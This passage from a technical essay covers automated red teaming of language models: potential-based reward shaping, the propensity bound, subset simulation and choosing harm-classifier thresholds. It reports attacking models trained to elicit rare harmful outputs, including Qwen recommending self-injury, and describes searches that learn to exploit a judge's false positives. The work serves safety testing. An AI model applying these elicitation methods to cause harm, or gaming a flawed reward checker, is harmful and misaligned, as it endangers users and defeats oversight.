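Some searches hold a conversation of several turns with the target, and a reward at the end gives little information about which turns helped. Giving a bonus whenever the target moves closer to failing provides feedback sooner, but the search may then learn to collect bonuses without making the target fail. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes an experiment in which a simulated cyclist received a bonus for moving towards its destination but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start.

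They proved that one form of bonus avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that says how promising each state is. In red teaming, the state is the conversation so far. Each step then earns its usual reward plus

γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which a reward counts for less when it comes one step later. A cyclist who rides away from the destination now loses what it gained by approaching, so riding in circles earns nothing.

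Suppose the potential is 0 at the start of a conversation, 0.3 once the target engages with the subject, 0.6 once it gives part of a harmful answer, and 0 again when the conversation ends. With γ = 1, a conversation that passes through both stages and ends on its third turn receives bonuses of 0.3, 0.3 and −0.6, which add up to zero. The total reward is therefore 1 if the last answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Without the final deduction, a failed attempt would receive 0.6.

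The same cancellation happens in general. When the discounted bonuses are added up over T steps, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

γ^T × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(first state) remains. The choice of attack can't change that amount, so the best attack policy under the original reward is still best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that a bonus of any other form changes the best policy in some environment.

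The guarantee requires a potential that depends only on the state and is zero at the end, and a bonus that uses the same discount factor as the search. A final potential above zero amounts to partial credit. A noisy judge can also keep the bonuses from cancelling by scoring the same conversation differently each time, so testers need to save each score and use it in both bonuses.

This method, called potential-based shaping, preserves the best policy but doesn't always make it easier to find. In a search with one prompt and one response, the only bonus is −Φ(first state), which is the same for every attack in a group and disappears when the group's mean is subtracted. The bonuses also cancel if the search gives each conversation a single undiscounted total. The bonuses can help only a method that learns from individual turns before the conversation ends, for instance by estimating how promising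 each state is.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* uses a simpler form of turn-by-turn feedback that lacks this guarantee. It treats each turn as a separate training example and rewards it according to how harmful the target's next reply is. A turn that draws a harmless reply therefore receives little reward, even if it makes a later success possible. The largest attacking model succeeded on 91% of HarmBench's requests with several turns and 79.5% with one. But the untrained model improved more with extra turns, from 33% to 60%, so the difference is not evidence for the turn-by-turn reward.

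### The propensity bound

Another approach is to estimate how likely the target is to give a harmful response, even if no sample has yet contained one. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 is a better starting point than one with a probability of one in a million, but a dozen responses to each would almost certainly all be harmless.

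Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced the propensity bound in 2025 to reveal such differences. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the target gives response y, and let s(y) be the judge's score for that response, between 0 and 1. The quantity of interest is the target's average score, E_p[s(y)], which for a yes-or-no score is the share of responses that show the behaviour.

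Now take a second model, called the proposal model, that shows the behaviour more readily and gives response y with probability q(y). A tester can sample responses from this model and correct for the difference between the two:

E_p[s(y)] = E_q[s(y) × p(y) ÷ q(y)]

This correction is called importance sampling, and it requires the proposal model to be able to produce every response that scores above zero. In practice, a few responses with very large ratios can dominate the estimate. The second step is to take logarithms. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

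log E_p[s(y)] ≥ E_q[log s(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)]

The right-hand side is the lower bound. If the proposal model can't produce some of the high-scoring responses, the bound is lower but still valid.

The bound rises when the proposal model's responses score well and the target would also be likely to give them. It is smoother than a sampled verdict because a language model assigns some probability to almost any response, and a small change in the prompt usually changes that probability only slightly. Suppose the proposal model gives only harmful responses, and the target is typically 10 million times less likely than the proposal model to give them for one prompt and 100,000 times less likely for another. The bounds are −7 and −5 in base-10 logarithms, so the search can tell the prompts apart without sampling a single failure from the target.

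Related work supports this method. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) found that importance sampling estimated the probabilities of small models' rare outputs better than direct sampling did. It applied importance sampling to the inputs rather than the responses. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao et al., 2025) uses learned proposals to sample a model's low-reward outputs, so that training can make them less likely.

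Transluce used the bound to train attacking models that write realistic prompts for open-weight models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and DeepSeek-V3. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which profiles the lab, the searches found previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes a case where the attacking model wrote as an anxious, depressed user and Qwen recommended self-injury. Neither account gives a rate for these behaviours.

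Computing the bound requires the probabilities that the target assigns to its responses, which aren't available for many commercial models. The bound can also be far below the true value. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the proposal model's responses and the target's own responses weighted by their scores. This gap can grow with length. If it averages 0.05 natural-log units per token, it reaches 10 units for a 200-token response, which is a factor of about 22,000.

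A loose bound does no harm if the gap is the same for every prompt, but an uneven gap can reverse the prompts' ranking. Suppose the target fails on one prompt once in 100,000 times and the bound is too low by a factor of 1,000, which gives a base-10 logarithm of −8. On a second prompt, the target fails once in a million times, but the bound is too low by only a factor of 10, which gives −7. The search then ranks the second prompt higher, although it is a tenth as likely to cause a failure.

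The gap is widest when the two models fail in different ways. A reader's comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a related method that interpolates between models, gives an example. If the second model's most common insult is "numbskull" and the target's is "buffoon", mixing in more of the second model makes only "numbskull" more common, so the trend gives a false estimate of how often the target insults people. A propensity bound based on such a model would also miss most of the target's own insults.

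The logarithm causes a different problem, because a response that scores zero makes the bound minus infinity. A practical version therefore needs a minimum score or some other way to exclude zeros. Suppose the minimum is 0.001. If a prompt makes both models give the same harmless answer, p and q are equal and the bound is −3. This is higher than the −7 for a prompt on which the proposal model is harmful and the target might be, so the search would end up producing harmless prompts. To avoid this, the minimum has to be smaller than the rarest failure rate that the search is meant to detect.

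Burzyński and colleagues compared the propensity bound with direct training and with their own method, which changes the target but not the judge. Their method starts training against a modified target that rarely refuses, moves to a harder version whenever a group's average score reaches 60 out of 100, and ends with the original target. The table gives success rates against the original targets, averaged over three runs.

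| | Direct training | Propensity bound | Gradually harder targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one behaviour: combinations with about 10% success or more | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Trained on eight behaviours: success on 39 new ones, Gemma | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| Trained on eight behaviours: success on 39 new ones, gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

The bound worked best when one attacking model trained on eight behaviours, and it almost always failed on a single hard behaviour. In many of the failed runs, the attacking model kept refusing to write attacks. Burzyński and colleagues tried to fix this for one behaviour by starting from a model that no longer refused, but only one of three runs had any success. Quadrupling the group size didn't help in any of three runs. The attacking model may have learned skills from easier behaviours that it needed for harder ones, which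 would also explain why direct training did so well on eight behaviours with gpt-oss-120b.

Burzyński and colleagues used a different proposal model from the one in Transluce's own work on such requests, so this is not a test of Transluce's exact method. The success rates also depend on the judge. When other models rescored a sample of the responses, different judges' verdicts matched 78% to 90% of the time.

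When a search works through gradually harder targets, an attack that works on a weakened target may not lead to one that works on the original. With three versions of the target instead of six, all three runs reached the original target and then failed against it. When an average score of 20 was enough to move to the next version, one run in three never reached the original.

### Subset simulation

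The propensity bound concerns the responses to a single prompt. Subset simulation, a method that engineers developed to estimate small probabilities of structural failure, can estimate how often a whole population of prompts draws an extreme response. It writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If one response in ten passes a first level of severity, one in ten of those passes a second level, and one in ten of those passes a third, then

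0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of all responses pass the third level. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied the method to language models. Their procedure has these steps:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from a fixed source, run the target on them and score the severity of each response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe responses. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold.
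3. Make small random changes to those 100 prompts until there are 1,000 again, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold. The rule for making changes has to preserve the relative frequencies of prompts in the original source.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the level of interest.

If the search has passed k intermediate thresholds and n of the last 1,000 responses reach the level of interest, the estimated probability is

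0.1^k × n ÷ 1,000

One test estimated how often OLMo-3-7B, an open model, produces a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The search set its first threshold at 479 tokens and its second at 992. About 385 of the last 1,000 responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.4%.

The first stage uses 1,000 responses and each later stage adds 900, so three stages use 2,800. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the relative error would be about 16% if the samples were independent, and direct sampling would need about 37,000 responses to achieve the same error. The actual advantage over direct sampling is smaller, because the prompts in each later stage descend from 100 prompts in the stage before and resemble one another. The advantage grows as events become rarer. Six stages can reach a probability of one in a million with 5,500 responses, whereas direct sampling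 would need a million responses to find one case on average.

Eshra and colleagues measured two kinds of severity, the length of a response and its repetitiveness. A program can calculate both exactly, so the threshold avoids a judge's false positives and misses. To measure repetitiveness, the program finds the share of two-token, three-token and four-token sequences that are distinct, multiplies the three shares together and subtracts the result from 1.

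The method reached its threshold in every test, on ten open-weight models and two commercial ones. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, the event was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough. In four tests, the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. The smallest probabilities the method estimated were around two to four in 10,000, and Eshra and colleagues say they have not validated much smaller ones.

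The estimates apply only to prompts from the source used to produce them. To make each prompt, Eshra and colleagues drew 200 random numbers and converted them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small language model. Nothing in this process makes the prompts resemble what people type. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The researchers present the estimates as controlled comparisons between targets, not as rates to expect in use.

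Using a harm classifier instead of a length count makes the estimate much harder to interpret. Suppose the target gives a harmful response to one prompt in a million, and the classifier catches all of these but wrongly flags one harmless response in 100,000. The classifier then flags about 11 responses in a million, of which ten are harmless. Subset simulation would estimate that flagged share correctly, so its answer would be eleven times the true failure rate. More samples would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct this bias.

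The simulation does make the false flags easier to check. In this example, the search would pass four intermediate thresholds and reach a probability of one in 10,000 after about 4,600 responses. About 110 of the last 1,000 responses would be flagged, and about ten of those would be real failures. A person could read all 110 in two hours and correct the estimate to one in a million. The correction would be rough, because the ten failures might all descend from one or two prompts. Reading the flags also wouldn't reveal harm that the classifier missed.

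A classifier that returns only yes or no can't guide the simulation when failures are rare, because almost every response in the first stage would tie at zero. Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can bias the estimate even with a graded score. Harm may also lack the intermediate levels that response length has, since a small change in the prompt may turn a complete refusal into complete compliance. If prompts that draw plain refusals surround some failures, the search can discard that whole region at the first threshold.

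### When a finer signal points the wrong way

A finer signal helps only if higher scores lead the search toward real failures. Suppose one style of attack always gets a relevant, detailed and harmless answer, which earns 0.50 under the formula a × (c + d) ÷ 200. A second style gets a fully harmful answer in 30% of attempts and a refusal in the rest, for an average reward of about 0.30. A search that follows the average reward will settle on the first style, which never gets a harmful answer, whereas an accurate yes-or-no reward would have led it to the second.

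Making the partial credit smaller does not reliably help when training compares candidates within a group. If the formula divides by the group's standard deviation without adding a constant to it, a credit of 0.001 can produce advantages as large as a credit of 0.5 would. Liu and colleagues' formula does add a constant.

Testers should check whether partial scores predict which prompts will lead to real failures when rewritten. They could take 100 prompts that scored about 0.5 and 100 that scored zero, have the search rewrite each one 50 times, and confirm any flagged responses by hand. If 0.4% of the rewrites in the first set caused real failures, compared with 0.1% in the second, they would find about 20 failures in the first set and five in the second. That would be fair evidence for keeping the partial credit, provided the 20 didn't all come from a few prompts.

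Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy without such evidence, because the cancellation works even if the potential is badly wrong. But a bad potential can still slow the search so much that it never finds that policy. Shaping also doesn't correct the reward at the end of the conversation, so if the classifier has an exploitable error, exploiting it remains as rewarding as before.

The propensity bound is a lower bound, so a prompt's true average score is at least as high as its bound. The bound can still rank two prompts in the wrong order, because it may be looser for one than for the other. Testers can check a bound by sampling the target directly. If the bound for a yes-or-no score is one in 1,000, then 3,000 responses have at least a 95% chance of including a flagged one. The same check for a bound of one in 10 million would take 30 million responses, so it is least practical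 at the start of a search, when the target's failures are rarest. Because the bound applies to the judge's scores, people still need to read the flagged responses to see whether the harm is real.

In subset simulation, the intermediate thresholds affect how well the search explores but not the probability being estimated. A misleading severity score can therefore make the simulation miss failures. Repeated runs reveal some of these misses, since a run that finds an isolated group of failures will give a higher estimate than one that doesn't. But if every run discards that group at the first threshold, the estimates will be similar and all too low. Direct sampling can expose the error if the failures are common enough to turn up in a few thousand responses.

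## Where to set the threshold

Moving the example classifier from the permissive setting A to the strict setting B lowers its false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1% but also lowers its recall from 90% to 50%. Studies of imperfect checkers have reached different conclusions about whether false positives or missed failures do more damage. The answer depends largely on how the search uses flags and how rare real failures are.

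### The gap in average reward

Take a search that earns 1 for every flag and 0 otherwise. A harmful response earns 1 when the classifier catches it, so its average reward equals the recall r. A harmless response earns 1 only when the classifier is wrong, so its average reward equals the false-positive rate f. The difference is

J = r − f = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

where the false-negative rate is the share of harmful responses that the classifier misses. Statisticians call J the Youden index. It is 0.88 for setting A and about 0.50 for setting B.

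J also determines how well the reward separates attacks. If an attack makes the target fail with probability p, its average reward is

p × r + (1 − p) × f = f + J × p

The term f is the same for every attack, so subtracting the group's mean during training removes it. When J is positive, attacks that succeed more often receive more reward on average. When J is zero, they receive the same reward as attacks that never succeed, and when J is negative, they receive less. The AdvBench evaluator that checks for refusal phrases flagged harmless responses slightly more often than harmful ones, so its J is about −0.06. A search that used it as a reward would tend to move slightly away from real failures.

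Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove this linear relation for random errors, assuming that the classifier is equally likely to miss any harmful response and equally likely to flag any harmless one. They acknowledge that a phrase that makes false positives more likely breaks this assumption. Each attack then has its own f, which no longer cancels. At setting A, an ordinary attack that succeeds in 1% of attempts scores about 0.029 on average. An attack that never succeeds but triggers a false flag in 5% of attempts scores 0.05, so the search moves toward it even though J is high.

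If testers know both error rates, they can replace each reward with (reward − f) ÷ J, which equals the true reward on average. The usual group formula undoes this correction by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so Cai and colleagues apply the correction after that step. According to Gupta and Joshi, with real checkers this kind of correction gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward. The choice of threshold still matters because the correction can't identify which flags are false.

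### Why J and precision disagree

J is higher at setting A, but precision is higher at setting B. J weights a one-point loss of recall and a one-point rise in the false-positive rate equally. With 10 harmful responses among 10,000, the loss of recall removes a tenth of a true flag on average, while the rise in the false-positive rate adds about 100 false flags.

Classifiers with the same J can have very different precision. The mathematics judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones has a J of 0.50, the same as setting B. At a base rate of 0.1%, a safety classifier with the judge's error rates would have a precision of about 0.25%, compared with 33% for setting B.

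J measures the average direction of learning, but a search learns from a limited number of candidates, and false flags add noise. If the classifier flags a share q of candidates, the number needed to detect a small difference between two attacks is roughly proportional to

q × (1 − q) ÷ J²

The table uses this formula to compare the settings at several base rates, assuming random errors.

| Base rate | Precision, setting A | Precision, setting B | Candidates A needs for each one B needs |
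|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 33% | 4.4 |
| 1% | 31% | 83% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 70% | 96% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 92% | 99% | 0.6 |

The settings are equally efficient at a base rate of about 2.3%. Below that, A's larger reward gap doesn't make up for the noise from its false flags. Above it, learning is faster with A, although B is still more precise. Training that divides by the group's standard deviation changes the effect of J in a related way. Gupta and Joshi note that J gives the exact scale of the signal only when training subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

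Precision describes what the search has collected, so it matters most when testers read the flags, store the flagged prompts or train on them. Neither J nor precision predicts what happens once the search finds an exploitable error, because both change as the search learns to produce that error.

### Evidence for precision

The clearest evidence for putting precision first comes from offline filtering, in which the filter only decides which examples enter the training set. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs for competition problems, then trained it on the programs that a filter accepted.

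One experiment kept the training set at 944 programs and varied the filter's errors. When wrong programs made up a quarter of the set, the success rate on new problems fell by 1.58 percentage points. When the filter missed three quarters of the correct programs, the rate changed by −0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to +0.63. Missing correct programs had almost no effect because the model had made 48 attempts at each problem, and enough correct programs remained to fill the set.

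Choosing a filter by J would have been a mistake here, because the filter with the lower J produced the better model. That filter misses three quarters of correct programs and accepts no wrong ones, which gives it a J of 0.25. The other accepts every correct program, but a quarter of the programs it accepts are wrong. Its J is about 0.92 if a fifth of all attempts are correct.

In another experiment, with 1,300 programs, the gain from training was almost proportional to precision. It was 7.4 points when every program was correct, 3.6 when half were and 1.9 when a quarter were. Wrong programs also made the model worse. When Zhou and colleagues removed the 236 wrong programs from a mixed set and trained on the remaining 708, the model did 1.27 points better despite fewer training steps.

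Their experiment on computer games had a more dramatic result but is less useful for choosing a threshold. A lenient check accepted 887 of 888 game projects, although only 73 of them launched without errors. Training on projects that passed this check brought no improvement, whereas training on the same number that passed a strict check raised the success rate from 8.8% to 13.6%. But the lenient check has a J of about 0.001, so J and precision both predict that it will fail, and the result doesn't show which measure is the better guide.

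In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for precision in reinforcement learning. They built an automated critic for AI agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. One model picks out the milestones in a recorded attempt, another checks whether the agent reached each one, a third looks for flaws in the evidence, and a fourth gives a yes-or-no verdict. On recorded attempts, adding the third model raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%. They chose this stricter version because false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour.

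However, the choice didn't require a lower J. About half the recorded attempts were successful, and the stated figures imply that J rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76. In AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, an agent completed 47.6% of the tasks before training, 51.7% after training with ZeroGUI, an existing judge, and 54.7% after training with OS-Themis. The advantage over ZeroGUI can't be attributed to precision alone, because on the recorded attempts OS-Themis had both higher precision (92.8% against 85.5%) and higher recall (82.3% against 70.9%).

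Li and colleagues recommend giving up a little recall only when recall is already high and the false-positive rate falls by more than recall does. Moving from setting A to setting B fails this test, because recall falls by 40 points and the false-positive rate by 1.9. Any stricter setting that lowered recall by more than two points would also fail, since A's false-positive rate is only 2%. This is a limitation of the test when failures are rare, because it compares rates and ignores that harmless responses far outnumber failures.

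A stricter rule doesn't always raise precision. When the researchers removed the model that gives the final verdict and required an agent to pass every milestone, recall fell to 5.0% and precision to 89.7%. Agents often completed a task despite a failed intermediate step, so the rule rejected most real successes.

### How much random error training can tolerate

Some researchers find that moderate errors of either kind do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs and corrupted the reward, which was the share of unit tests a program passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to invert every test result for all 16 attempts at it.

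Without errors, the model's average score late in training was 0.890. It stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups inverted, and fell by two points at 30%. The best score fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. Each setting had only three to six runs, and the uncertainty is considerable. At 20%, the 95% interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2p, which is also the value of J when both error rates are p. At 20%, 60% of the training signal remains, and it still points in the right direction. Errors that differ within a group did more harm. The best score was 0.900 without errors. At an error rate of 10%, it fell to 0.891 when the researchers inverted whole groups and to 0.854 when they inverted individual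 test results. A safety classifier can easily misjudge one response in a group and not the others, so the result for whole groups is probably too optimistic for red teaming.

The paper also includes a grid of 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, each between 5% and 50%. With 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, the best score was 0.896. With the rates swapped, it was 0.878. The difference might mean false positives are slightly worse, but each combination had only one random seed, and the design can't separate the two kinds of error.

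For each group, the program randomly decided whether to turn every pass into a failure and, separately, whether to turn every failure into a pass. If only one change happens, all 16 attempts receive the same reward and the group is silent. If both happen, the rewards are inverted. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of each outcome, apart from a minor complication from a penalty for badly formatted answers. The grid therefore measures how well training copes with silent and inverted groups. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as support for preferring precision, as does *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, but Plesner and colleagues now say that it doesn't establish such a preference.

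They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Both judges had a recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. The model trained with the larger judge reached a score of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for the one trained with the smaller judge. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the true score fell. High recall was not enough, though we can't tell from one run per judge which difference between the judges mattered.

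Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when trained with flipped rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### When successes are rare

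The experiments on precision and tolerance used tasks where successes are common. The competition programmer solved about 20% of new problems before filtering began, and the Python model scored 0.487 before training. Even the game projects launched without errors about 8% of the time, which is eighty times the target's failure rate in the example with a 0.1% base rate.

A search for rare failures has to account for recall, which the 944-program experiment could ignore. Suppose the target fails in 0.1% of attempts at each goal, and the search makes 1,000 attempts per goal. A perfect classifier would flag at least one real failure on 63% of goals. If it missed three quarters of failures at random, that would fall to 22%. More attempts can make up for the missed failures, but the experiment didn't count these extra attempts because it held the number of training examples for each problem fixed.

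Zhou and colleagues limit their ranking of errors to offline filtering because it did not hold in reinforcement learning. There they used groups of eight and 50 problems that the model initially solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. The table compares a correct checker with one that accepted a quarter of wrong programs and one that rejected a quarter of correct ones. Both faulty checkers had a J of 0.75.

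| Checker | Silent groups | Share of programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.8% | 69.6% |
| Accepts a quarter of wrong programs | 36.7% | 62.9% |
| Rejects a quarter of correct programs | 14.1% | 60.8% |

With a correct checker, all eight programs in a group often passed, which left training no differences to learn from. If the checker wrongly fails each correct program with a probability of one quarter, a group of eight correct programs will all pass only 10% of the time. These errors therefore created more differences to learn from, but the differences were false, and training moved the model away from correct programs. False negatives looked slightly worse than false positives here, the reverse of the ranking under offline filtering. On held-out problems, the difference was too uncertain to show which error was worse. Rad and colleagues compared the errors at equal J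 and found false positives worse, so there is no consistent ranking for reinforcement learning.

When successes are rare, hiding some of them has the opposite effect and makes silent groups more common. With a base rate of 0.1% and groups of twelve, a perfect classifier leaves 98.8% of groups silent, and one that misses a quarter of successes leaves 99.1% silent. A classifier that instead flags a quarter of harmless responses leaves only about 3% silent, but more than 99% of its flags are false. Neither result resembles what happened in the programming experiment.

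Rare failures also make it hard to know what a strict threshold does. Gupta and Joshi cite theoretical work showing that the accuracy an imperfect checker can reach depends on its behavior at false-positive rates near zero, which small tests can't predict. Two classifiers may look identical at a false-positive rate of 2% and differ greatly at 0.001%, where a search for one-in-a-million failures would need to operate.

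### Recall and the cost of a confirmed finding

The case for favouring recall is that a rare failure may take thousands of attempts to produce, whereas discarding a false flag may take only a moment. Direct tests of this strategy on rare harmful behaviour are hard to find. Li and colleagues partly support it by warning that low recall makes rewards sparse and learning slow. Zhou and colleagues also cite work by Gureja and colleagues in which relaxing a requirement to pass every test recovered useful training data, because a language model had written the tests.

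There is evidence that an imprecise checker can help if its verdicts aren't final. Gupta and Joshi studied models trained on the majority vote among their own answers. When they used a checker with a precision of only 25% to 39% to give some votes more weight, results improved for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Results got worse when they used the same checker to discard answers.

When the search doesn't learn from its flags, testers can choose the threshold that lets them find and confirm failures with the least effort. Suppose they have scored 10,000 candidates at a base rate of 0.1%, reviewed every flag at setting B, and found five failures. To find four more, they could lower the threshold to setting A and review about 194 more flags from the same candidates, or they could stay at setting B and generate another 8,000 candidates, which would add about 12 flags to review.

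Lowering the threshold requires 8,000 fewer candidates but about 182 more reviews. The two options cost the same when one review costs as much as about 44 candidates (8,000 ÷ 182). The cost of a candidate includes running both the target and the classifier. The table gives the full cost of one confirmed finding, measured in candidates.

| Cost of reviewing one flag | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
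| 1 candidate | 1,134 | 2,003 |
| 44 candidates | 2,132 | 2,132 |
| 100 candidates | 3,431 | 2,300 |
| 1,000 candidates | 24,311 | 4,998 |

If a candidate costs one cent and a person paid $30 an hour takes a minute to review a flag, each review costs as much as 50 candidates, and setting B is slightly cheaper. If a second model can review the flag for five cents, setting A is much cheaper. Setting A is also better when each candidate is expensive, for instance when the target is an agent that works for several minutes before the classifier can score it. Setting B is better when reviews need a specialist.

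The break-even point hardly depends on how rare the failures are, because a lower base rate raises the number of candidates and the number of false flags per finding in almost the same proportion. The two settings take equal effort when one review takes as much effort as generating about 44 candidates, whether the base rate is 0.1% or one in a million. Even at 10%, the figure is only about 49. Rarity alone is therefore a poor reason for a permissive threshold. The choice depends on how much effort it takes to confirm a flag compared with generating another candidate.

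If the classifier returns a graded score, testers doing repeated sampling don't have to choose a threshold in advance. They can save every score and read the responses from highest to lowest. It makes sense to stop when finding another failure further down the list would take more effort than finding one by sampling new responses.

### When the search learns from its flags

The calculation changes when the search uses unconfirmed flags as rewards, because false flags then affect the search as well as taking time to review. At a base rate of 0.1%, setting B is the better choice even if reviews take no time, since the search acts on the flags before anyone reviews them. With setting A, the search needs more than four times as many candidates to detect the same difference between attacks.

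Precision matters even more in an evolutionary search, because when failures are this rare, most of the prompts it stores and rewrites at setting A never produced a failure. The programming experiments suggest that false positives in the collection hurt results, but they only tested precision down to 25%, far above setting A's 4%.

If someone confirms the flags before the search receives any reward, J and precision no longer conflict. Reliable confirmation removes nearly all the false positives, which raises setting A's precision to nearly 100% while its recall stays at 0.9. At a base rate of 0.1%, the search then needs less than a fifth as many candidates as it would with unconfirmed flags from setting B. The break-even point in the cost comparison is still about 44 candidates.

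Reinforcement learning may produce flags faster than people can confirm them. At a base rate of 0.1%, setting A would produce about 50 flags in 200 groups of twelve, and one person could read those in an hour. If the base rate rose to 5%, the same number of groups would produce about 150 flags. Larger runs would need a second classifier to confirm the flags, and the search could still exploit errors that both classifiers share.

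When flags are used directly as rewards, the main reason not to rely on J is that the search can exploit the classifier's errors. A stricter threshold helps only if it removes the responses the search has learned to produce. If the classifier gives a harmless response a score of 0.99, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 still leaves that response fully rewarded and removes some real failures with lower scores. In that case, the testers need to correct the classifier rather than adjust the threshold.

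### Moving the threshold during a search

The threshold could reasonably move in either direction as a search progresses. When unconfirmed flags are the reward and errors are random, the stricter setting B is better until the base rate passes about 2.3%, and the more permissive setting A is better after that. This is a reason to start strict and become more permissive.

A threshold keeps working only if the false-positive rate stays the same, and it may not. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers got stronger. In another study, a weak judge awarded credit for medical criteria during training, and the share of newly awarded credit that was wrong grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi say that such drift is still mainly a hypothesis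 for checkers with a reference answer.

A change of that size can reverse the choice. At a base rate of 5%, setting A needs about 0.8 times as many candidates as setting B. If both false-positive rates rise fivefold, to 10% and 0.5%, setting A needs 1.6 times as many. The cost comparison for confirmed flags also shifts toward setting B. The two settings break even when a review costs as much as about 46 candidates before the rise, and about 9 after it. Testers should therefore base the decision on flags from the current search, since a test set collected beforehand won't show the change.

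A strict threshold also requires fewer candidates per success as the search improves. In the experiments on computer games, the share of projects passing the strict check rose from 4.6% to 9.8% and then to 17.5% over successive rounds with one model, so the number of projects needed for each accepted one fell from about 22 to 6. In red teaming, setting B needs 889 more candidates per real failure than setting A at a base rate of 0.1%, but only 18 more at 5%. Once the search finds failures more often, there is little reason to keep a permissive threshold if checking the flags is slow or the classifier seems to be getting worse.

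Testers could begin with repeated sampling at setting A and confirm every flag. A batch of 10,000 candidates would produce about 209 flags, about nine of them real failures, and a person could read them all in three and a half hours. The testers could use the confirmed failures to start an evolutionary search or train an attacking model, so that neither starts from false flags. If nobody will confirm later flags, they could then switch to setting B, and lower the threshold again only if a sample shows that failures have become common and the false-positive rate hasn't risen. This schedule is based only on arithmetic, and nobody seems to have tested it against a fixed threshold in red teaming.

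A judge that outputs only yes or no can still be made more or less strict by running it several times or using several models. Li and colleagues tested rules that accept an attempt if any, most or all of the models output yes. Requiring a yes from every model favours precision, while requiring only one favours recall.

Changing the threshold also changes what counts as a success. At a base rate of 0.1%, switching from setting B to setting A raises the share of flagged candidates from 0.15% to 2.1%, even if the target's behaviour stays the same. An evolutionary search needs to reassess the prompts already in its archive at the new threshold, or old and new entries will have met different standards. In group-based training, all the candidates in a group need the same threshold. If testers save the original scores, they can recalculate the success rate for the whole search at one threshold and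 see whether an apparent improvement came from the attacks or from the new threshold.

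## Checking the classifier while the search runs

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidate responses, 10 of them harmful. At setting A, the permissive threshold, the classifier flags about 209 responses, 9 correctly and 200 wrongly. Testers can send those 209 to a second classifier and keep only the ones it also flags. If the second classifier also catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first classifier's, about 8 true flags (9 × 0.9) and 4 false ones (200 × 0.02) remain. Precision rises from 4% to about 67%.

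Together, the two permissive checks find more real failures and flag fewer harmless responses than the strict setting B alone, which flags 5 real failures and about 10 harmless responses. The second check runs on only about 2% of the candidates, so testers can use a model that would be too slow or expensive to run on all 10,000.

Together, the two checks have a recall of 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) and a false-positive rate of 0.0004 (0.02 × 0.02). That false-positive rate is still too high for very rare failures. At a base rate of one in a million, about 490 false flags would pass both checks for every true one.

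### Judges that make the same mistakes

The calculation needs the second classifier's false-positive rate on responses the first wrongly flagged, which may be much higher than its rate on ordinary harmless responses. If the second classifier keeps half of the 200 false flags, precision rises only to about 7%. This is realistic, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did little better than chance on some of the responses another judge had flagged. For most of the remaining flags to be true, the second classifier can keep at most about 4% of the false ones.

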